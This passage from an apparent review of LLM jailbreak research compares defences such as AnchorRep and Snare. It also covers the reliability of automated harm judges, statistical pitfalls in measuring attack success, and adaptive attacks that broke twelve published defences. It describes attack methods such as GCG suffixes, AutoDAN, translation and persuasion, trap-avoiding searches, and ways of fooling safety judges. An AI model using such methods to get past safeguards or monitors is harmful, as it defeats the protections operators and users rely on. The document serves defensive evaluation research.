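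Training on 30 harmful requests, with no attacks, takes 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Wertheizer and colleagues tested the result with about 2,000 GCG attacks built on 20 undefended models. The table gives manually checked attack success rates and the change in how often the model refused harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Change in false refusals |
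|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.0% | 1.1% | +4.1 points |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.9% | 0% | +6.1 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.5% | 0.4% | −7.7 points |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.3% | 0% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 1.1% | 1.0% | +6.2 points |

The paper emphasises that transferred attacks succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on all five models with AnchorRep, but on four of them the success rate was already below 3% without it. Only Mistral provides a meaningful test of whether AnchorRep stops transfer, and its success rate fell by a large amount.

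For Llama 3, the result depends on the manual checks. The automatic judge recorded a rise from 2.5% to 2.9%. Wertheizer and colleagues reclassified many flagged replies as failed attacks because they contained nothing an attacker could use, such as one about an invented mind-reading device. The rule is reasonable, but the people applying it had also designed the defence. On Mistral, the manual checks made almost no difference.

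AnchorRep had little effect on general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell by at most 1.5 points, and conversation scores hardly changed. False refusals are a bigger concern. On a second collection of harmless prompts, Vicuna's refusal rate rose by 12.8 points.

The balance is also delicate. On Mistral, Wertheizer and colleagues varied γ, the weight on similarity, and kept the other weights fixed. The conversation scores are on a ten-point scale.

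| γ | Transfer ASR | Change in false refusals | Change in conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +32.4 points | −0.29 |
| 0.18 | 0% | +76.4 points | −1.42 |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 1.1% | +4.1 points | −0.05 |
| 1.4 | 0.5% | +49.0 points | −2.34 |

Every setting stopped the attacks, but only one left a usable chatbot. The similarity term seems to matter mainly because, at the right strength, it stops the refusal term from making the model refuse everything. This strength differs between models, so a developer would have to find it again for each new one.

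Circuit Breakers, RepBend and CRL stopped transferred attacks on Mistral about as well as AnchorRep, with attack success rates of 1.0% to 1.9%. However, these three methods made the model reply with gibberish to 10% to 34% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, while AnchorRep caused no gibberish replies. RMU had almost no effect on the attacks.

This comparison probably favours AnchorRep. Wertheizer and colleagues arrived at its design after about 300 training runs and tuned it for each model, but retrained the other four from published recipes. The results also vary widely between versions of the same method. The public version of Circuit Breakers for Mistral produced gibberish for 83% of these prompts, compared with 22% for the retrained one. A model that produces gibberish on these prompts may still be useful. Llama 3 trained with Circuit Breakers did so for 77% of them, but its conversation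 score fell by only 0.18.

An attacker with access to the defended model can search for new attacks on it. Wertheizer and colleagues tested this with five existing attack methods, using 100 requests for each method and model. AnchorRep lowered the success rate in 21 of 25 cases and never raised it. On Mistral, the rate fell by 36 percentage points for GCG and by 74 for AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm.

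Other attacks still worked against AnchorRep. One that changes embeddings directly succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models, though only someone running the model can use it. TAP, in which a language model rewrites the request, succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 3, compared with 50% without the defence. The attacker had the defended model's parameters but used standard attacks, none aimed specifically at AnchorRep's weak points, although Wertheizer and colleagues call these tests adaptive.

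### Snare's traps for the search

Like DARCY, *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) plants decoys in the model to try to mislead the search program. Du, Fang and colleagues first called the defence TrapSuffix, and the transfer results for Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini described earlier come from their paper on it.

Du and colleagues chose 100 trap suffixes made of tokens that are rare in ordinary text, then trained a LoRA adapter to make them attractive to a search. One of the four trap losses works on the gradient. Let G(v) be the search's estimate of how much token v would change its loss, with lower values being better for the attacker. For a trap token v*, the training loss is

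max{ 0, G(v*) − min_{v≠v*} G(v) + δ }

with a margin δ of 0.19. If the trap token scores −1.0 and the best other token −1.2, the loss is 0.39, so training continues to make the trap look better. Once the trap scores −1.4, the loss is zero. Another term trains the model to answer a request containing a trap suffix harmlessly but without refusing. An attack that stops when it no longer sees a refusal phrase will then stop too early.

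If an attack succeeds anyway, its suffix may contain trap tokens, which the operator can detect. Du and colleagues count such an attack as a failure. By that measure, Snare reduced the average ASR from 53% to 1% across five attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna-13B. (The paper's conclusion gives "below 0.01%", but its results give 0.01 as a proportion, which is 1%.) The table counts actual jailbreaks out of 300 attempts per attack, 100 on each model.

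| Attack | Jailbreaks without Snare | Jailbreaks with Snare | Of these, not traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 106 | 9 | 5 |
| Probe (a faster GCG) | 91 | 5 | 4 |
| AutoDAN | 139 | 4 | 1 |
| JSAA (simulated annealing) | 256 | 15 | 5 |
| Search designed for transfer | 208 | 91 | 0 |
| Total | 800 | 124 | 15 |

The actual success rate with Snare was about 8%. That is still a large improvement, but the search designed for transfer succeeded 30% of the time. Tracing helps only if the operator acts on it before the user receives the reply, or can punish the user afterwards.

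Tracing could also produce false alarms. Du and colleagues flag any prompt that contains a trap token. They set the threshold at the 80th percentile of scores for ordinary prompts, so at most 20% of those prompts would be flagged, though the true figure could be much lower.

Du and colleagues took their harmful training requests from JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 requests, and also tested Snare on it. The results therefore don't show how well Snare works on new requests. Most scores on multiple-choice tests of general ability changed little, although Vicuna's MMLU score fell from 54.6% to 50.4%. Vicuna's score on a science test rose from 8.8% to 26.2%, but 8.8% is far below what guessing would normally score, so the change probably reflects the format of its answers. These tests don't measure false refusals.

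In one experiment, Du and colleagues gave the attacker knowledge of the defence by letting GCG avoid 20% to 100% of the trap suffixes while attacking Qwen. GCG failed on all 25 requests at every percentage. When it could avoid every trap, its suffixes contained none, so a successful attack would have been untraceable.

Zero successes in 25 attempts is weak evidence of robustness. It is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11%, and GCG succeeded on only 16% of a sample of this kind without any defence. Du and colleagues also removed the four trap losses one or two at a time, and GCG still never succeeded, so the test is too easy to show which parts of Snare are necessary. Giving the list of traps to the search designed for transfer would be more revealing. All 91 of that search's successes contained trap tokens, and it is unclear how many it would have had without them.

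Suffixes built on the original versions of the three models failed completely on the versions defended with Snare, which is useful to an operator who fine-tunes a public model. But Snare may also affect other models. Suffixes built on the defended Qwen worked on 51% of requests to another open model, Yi-1.5, compared with 25% for suffixes built on the original Qwen.

### The cost of finding a new attack

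Training can weaken attacks it didn't include. AnchorRep's training included no attacks, yet it weakened most of those tested. Cheng and colleagues' agent also improved against attacks that weren't part of its training. But both defences left some attacks almost as effective as before, so the common objection to all of these defences, that they stop only the attacks used in training, is still partly right.

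Defenders can reply that security only requires making new attacks hard to find, not removing every attack. Du and colleagues provide some direct evidence for this. They ran GCG with full information about the traps and up to 4,000 search steps, and it still found no working suffix for Qwen.

But an attacker can switch to another search when GCG isn't working. Across the three models protected by Snare, switching from GCG to the search designed for transfer raised the number of jailbreaks from 9 to 91. The effort needed to break a defence is that of the successful attack that takes the least effort, so an estimate based on running one search for longer can be far too high.

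The effort an attack takes also depends on how often the attacker has to repeat the search. A search that takes a day would deter most people if every request needed its own suffix, but not if they could reuse a published universal trigger.

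## How attacks and defences are tested

An attack's measured success rate can depend more on how the responses are judged than on the attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight known jailbreaks on three open models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 harmful requests. One attack translates each request into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Guarani. Its success rate was 96.0% when responses were scored with a list of refusal phrases, 62.7% with a classifier, and 2.7% with a language model.

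### Three judges for the same attacks

The first judge counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the phrases on the list, as Zou and colleagues' did. The second is a classifier that other researchers had trained on people's preferences between pairs of replies. The third is Qwen3-30B, which follows the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a published judge. It decides whether the reply is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates from 1 to 5 how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. The instructions combine these as

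z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

and a reply counts as a success if z is above 0.5. A reply with a 3 for both ratings just misses.

The table gives average success rates over the three models.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| GCG suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
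| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack ranks first of the eight attacks with the first two judges and last with the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the selected replies from Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 just translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help the attacker either.

The measured success of GCG suffixes also depends on how responses are judged. On Vicuna, the suffixes raised the success rate from 30% to 90% when responses were checked for refusal phrases, but from 24% to 34%, only five more requests out of 50, when a language model judged them.

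Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for most of the replies, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is right. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts labelled each reply. Matching refusal phrases agreed with their majority vote about 80% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks, so an attack that never worked would appear to have an ASR of 23%. A BERT-based classifier missed 74% of the jailbreaks.

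### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, a small single-author study, Gao (2026) compared four judges with people's labels on 596 replies, about 270 of which were harmful by majority vote. Precision is the share of a judge's flagged replies that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that it flags. The last column gives the success rate that each judge would report for these replies, which follows from its precision and recall. The correct rate is 45%.

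| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models that Gao prompted to act as judges. He didn't tune the prompts, and larger models might do much better.

Gao recommends multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision. This lowers the classifier's 53% to 44%, which is close to correct, but it also slightly lowers Qwen2.5-7B's 8%, which was already too low. Also dividing by recall corrects both, since 8.4% × 0.94 / 0.174 is about 45%. The correction works only if the judge is as accurate on the new replies as on those used to measure its precision and recall.

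Replies that an automated judge marks as harmful often aren't. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) attacked four open models, used a version of StrongREJECT to pick out apparently harmful replies, and had people label 6,642 of them. Only 1,437, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) The raters counted partial compliance as harmful even if the information was wrong, which favoured the attacks.

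They then tested four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier, on a subset in which half the replies were harmful. The judges' average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The subset understates their accuracy in ordinary use because it leaves out all the plain refusals that StrongREJECT had recognised. But the replies a judge flags are counted as successful attacks, so a high rate of false alarms among them is still a serious problem. Using several judges doesn't solve it, because they were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

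A judge can also agree with people on almost every reply and still be unreliable when it reports a successful attack. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and a judge flags 15 of them along with 15 harmless ones. It labels 98% of the replies correctly, but half of the replies it counts as successful attacks are harmless.

Comparisons between models have a further problem, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

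TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the judge's recall and FPR is the share of harmless replies it flags. Suppose two chatbots each have an α of 50%. A judge with a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first chatbot's replies will report 46%. If the same judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second chatbot's replies, it will report 60%. Its accuracy is 80% on both, yet the second chatbot looks less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

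### Attacks on the scorers

Automated judges are models, so a search program can attack them. In *White-to-Black* (2019), Gil, Chai and colleagues trained a network to imitate HotFlip's letter swaps on their own toxicity classifier. They then used the network to attack Google's Perspective API without access to its model. They changed an average of five characters in each of 136 toxic sentences. Perspective's average toxicity score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and its label changed in 42% of cases.

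Some of those labels changed only from "toxic" to "uncertain", which in this study meant a score between 0.3 and 0.7. The changes hardly affected people, who called 87.6% of altered sentences toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered toxic ones. The altered sentences they saw came from a version of the attack that usually changed more letters.

ADEM, a 2017 model that scores replies in open conversation from 1 to 5, was even easier to fool. It uses embeddings of the conversation c, a reference reply r and the reply being scored, r̂:

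score = (cᵀM r̂ + rᵀN r̂ − α) / β

M and N are learned matrices, and α and β are constants. For a given conversation and reference, the score is a linear function of the embedding r̂, so there is always a direction in which moving r̂ raises the score. However, it is hard for an attacker to find a real sentence whose embedding lies in that direction.

*Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) searched 470,000 Twitter replies for one that ADEM, a model that scores dialogue responses, would rate highly. ADEM gave the original human replies an average score of 2.75. Using the gradient to choose candidates raised the average to 3.62, and scoring the whole collection and taking the best reply raised it to 3.93. People gave the top-scoring replies an average of 1.9. When one user was getting over a cold, ADEM scored an offer of an autographed item above a reply hoping that the cold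 would clear up.

The reply "fantastic! how are you?" was close to a universal trigger for the scorer. It scored higher than the original human reply in 87% of conversations. Reversing the word order of the human replies left their average score at 2.75.

Newer judges have similar weaknesses. Gao added one sentence of refusal to the start of harmful replies that each judge had correctly flagged. This changed 39% to 88% of the verdicts for the three general-purpose models, but only 0.4% for the HarmBench classifier. Gao then used GCG to find suffixes that changed the classifier's verdict on 21 of 30 replies. Some judges could therefore rate a chatbot as safe when it apologises and then complies, just as a check for refusal phrases rates one as unsafe when it begins with "Sure" and then gives harmless advice.

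An attack can benefit from a judge's mistakes without deliberately targeting the judge. Best-of-N sends many slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply that a judge scores as most harmful, so it tends to select replies that the judge has wrongly labelled harmful. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, it had the highest attack success rate before they corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards.

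Mehrabi and colleagues checked for this problem by having the attacker choose its messages using only Toxic-bert and then scoring the replies with the other two classifiers. The attack was about as successful as when it used all three, which is good evidence that it didn't merely exploit Toxic-bert, although the classifiers may share some errors.

### How far people agree

Researchers usually treat human labels as the standard, but people disagree about toxicity and relevance. Fleiss' kappa measures how much more often raters agree than they would by chance:

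κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, and Pₑ is the share that would agree if raters chose labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

For Mehrabi and colleagues' attacks, agreement between workers, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.44 for the coherence of conversations with UAT to 0.59 for the relevance of UTSC-1's messages. For toxicity it was 0.53 to 0.58. About 20% of replies were toxic, so labels assigned at random at that rate would agree 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the time. A kappa of 0.53 therefore means that two workers agreed on about 85% of replies and disagreed on about 15%, which is a lot when only 20% are toxic. Taking the majority of three ratings, as is usual, removes some of this noise.

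Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the labels are the same. Gao had two people check 80 of the replies that had fooled the judges, and they agreed on 75. If they labelled all 75 "harmful", the agreement expected by chance would be about 94%, the same as the actual agreement, so kappa would be about zero. Gao therefore reported the raw agreement. He found that the added refusal had misled a person as well in two of the five disagreements.

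### Sample sizes, repeated attempts and lucky triggers

Even with a perfect judge, a small test gives an uncertain result. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for success rates near 0 or 1, where the usual approximation is poor. For an observed rate p in n attempts, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Ten successes in 100 conversations give an interval of 5.5% to 17.4%, so the true rate could be three times higher at one end than at the other. No successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

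This formula assumes independent attempts, but all the requests that share a trigger depend on the same search. Testing three triggers on 25 requests each gives 75 replies but only three outputs of the search. One lucky trigger can account for the whole result, as it did when Meade and colleagues attacked Llama 2 13B. They ask researchers to report results over a stated number of runs.

Suppose a researcher builds 20 triggers and each independently has a 10% chance of working on a chatbot. The chance that at least one works is

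1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If each search has a 10% chance of finding a working trigger, 20 independent searches have an 88% chance of finding at least one. A paper that reports only the best trigger will therefore probably report a success, even though 18 of the 20 searches fail on average. The 88% is relevant to an operator whose attackers can try all 20 triggers, while the 10% shows how reliable the search is. A researcher who picks the best trigger should also measure its success on requests that weren't used to choose it.

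If 20 triggers each succeed on 10% of requests, and their successes are independent, at least one will succeed on about 88% of requests. The true figure is lower if the triggers tend to succeed on the same requests. If all 20 work on the same tenth of requests and no others, their combined success rate is still 10%. The same applies to repeated attempts with a single trigger, so the success rate for N attempts can't be calculated from the average for one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore estimates how the probability of success varies between requests, and uses this to predict the result of many attempts from a smaller sample.

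Researchers have often compared attacks that were allowed very different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a 2023 study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for GCG. The study sampled 392 replies to each request for its own method and counted a success if any one of them succeeded, but it sampled only one reply for GCG. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

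To test how much repetition alone can achieve, researchers sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, using unusually random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, although that study used a different judge. A fair test of an attack therefore needs a baseline of plain requests given the same number of attempts.

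Some of the requests in that earlier study were not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests from its political activities category and found that answering only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each plain request from Llama 2 7B at a normal setting. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% when they checked the replies for refusal phrases and 50% when a language model judged them. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic.

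The number of replies an attack is allowed to draw can reverse a ranking. With the language model as judge, an attack on Vicuna that rewrites the request scored 32 points higher than one based on nested fiction, but it could draw up to 25 replies and the other only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack five replies, the rewriting attack scored 50 points lower than the nested-fiction attack. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not be the only cause.

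The judge's scores may also vary. *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines randomness in both the chatbot's replies and the judge's scores, and cites earlier work that found safety tests need several runs despite the cost.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

A test of a defence is adaptive if the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack accordingly. Computer security specialists assume such an attacker, as cryptographers have since the nineteenth century, because a system that is safe only while its design stays secret is likely to fail once the design leaks. Most of the defences against triggers described earlier were tested on attacks that had been adapted to them only slightly or not at all.

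In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, each with a method they expected to work against it. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Defence | Type | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | Above 95% |
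| RPO | Changes to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Every attempt got past it |
| MELON | Hidden check | 95% |

Tests using fixed lists of known attacks had given very different results. The attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

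Against the MELON defence, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without using knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with it. A strong search therefore accounted for most of the success, and developers may gain little by keeping a defence secret.

Nasr and colleagues also invited more than 500 people to attack the defences. Participants succeeded in every scenario, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of a selected subset. The human result combines all participants' attempts, so it is better evidence of what a large community can do than of what any one attacker can do.

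The researchers checked every successful attack by hand, so mistakes by a judge can't explain these results. They tested the defences on different tasks, so they warn against ranking them by score. They think filters are still worth using against unsophisticated attackers.

The evidence on chatbot triggers is less direct than the headline suggests. Of the 12 defences, only RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten were tested against prompt injection. The 12 don't include perplexity filters, SmoothLLM, erase-and-check, AnchorRep or Snare. The success rates count any attack that gets through, so they don't show that one reusable trigger would succeed as often.

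In Wertheizer and colleagues' tests, GCG suffixes built on other models succeeded less than 2% of the time against a version of Mistral defended with Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded every time against the same defence. The models and requests were different, but a gap that large suggests that resistance to transferred suffixes is very weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

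### How much effort to allow the attacker

Defenders can object that no real attacker has unlimited resources. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power and say they weren't measuring how hard each defence is to break. Their results therefore don't show whether a defence fails within minutes or holds out for a week, and an operator might still find the second kind worth using.

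They answer that a defence should be judged on its own strength, not on the attacker's limits. Cryptography does rely on limits to an attacker's computing power, but breaking a modern cipher would take more computation than anyone can perform. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours protects only against attackers who can't rent such a cluster.

This is convincing for universal triggers, because many people can use a trigger found in one search, but less convincing for attacks that need a new search for every request.

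A fair budget should also count computation separately from messages sent to the target. GCG's usual settings test 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. An attacker can run these tests privately on an open model, but sending 256,000 suspicious messages to a company's chatbot is likely to attract attention. Schwinn and colleagues report that asking commercial models to judge harmful text often led to suspended accounts.

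A realistic test of a commercial chatbot would therefore allow plenty of private computation but relatively few messages to the chatbot. A test of a defence built into an open model need not limit messages, since the attacker can run the model at home. In both cases, success rates at several budgets would be more useful than a single figure because they show how much extra work the defence creates for the attacker.

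### Tests of current chatbots

The studies of judges and repeated attempts mostly use open models, many of them several years old. Schwinn and colleagues left out commercial chatbots because companies change them without notice and because of the suspended accounts. Their reasons are good, but as a result the most careful measurements cover chatbots that few people use.

Evidence on universal triggers has the same gap, since the newest commercial chatbots in Du and colleagues' transfer tests were GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Nasr and colleagues tested Google's Model Armor with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they used prompt injections rather than a trigger that works on many requests.

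Developers can test their own newest models without risking account suspension, and they can give testers access to the parameters. If a developer reports a low attack success rate (ASR) in a system card, the safety report released with a new model, readers need to know whether the attacks came from a fixed list or were adapted to the model's defences, and how many times each request was attempted. A low ASR against suffixes published in 2023 would show only that the developer had dealt with those suffixes.
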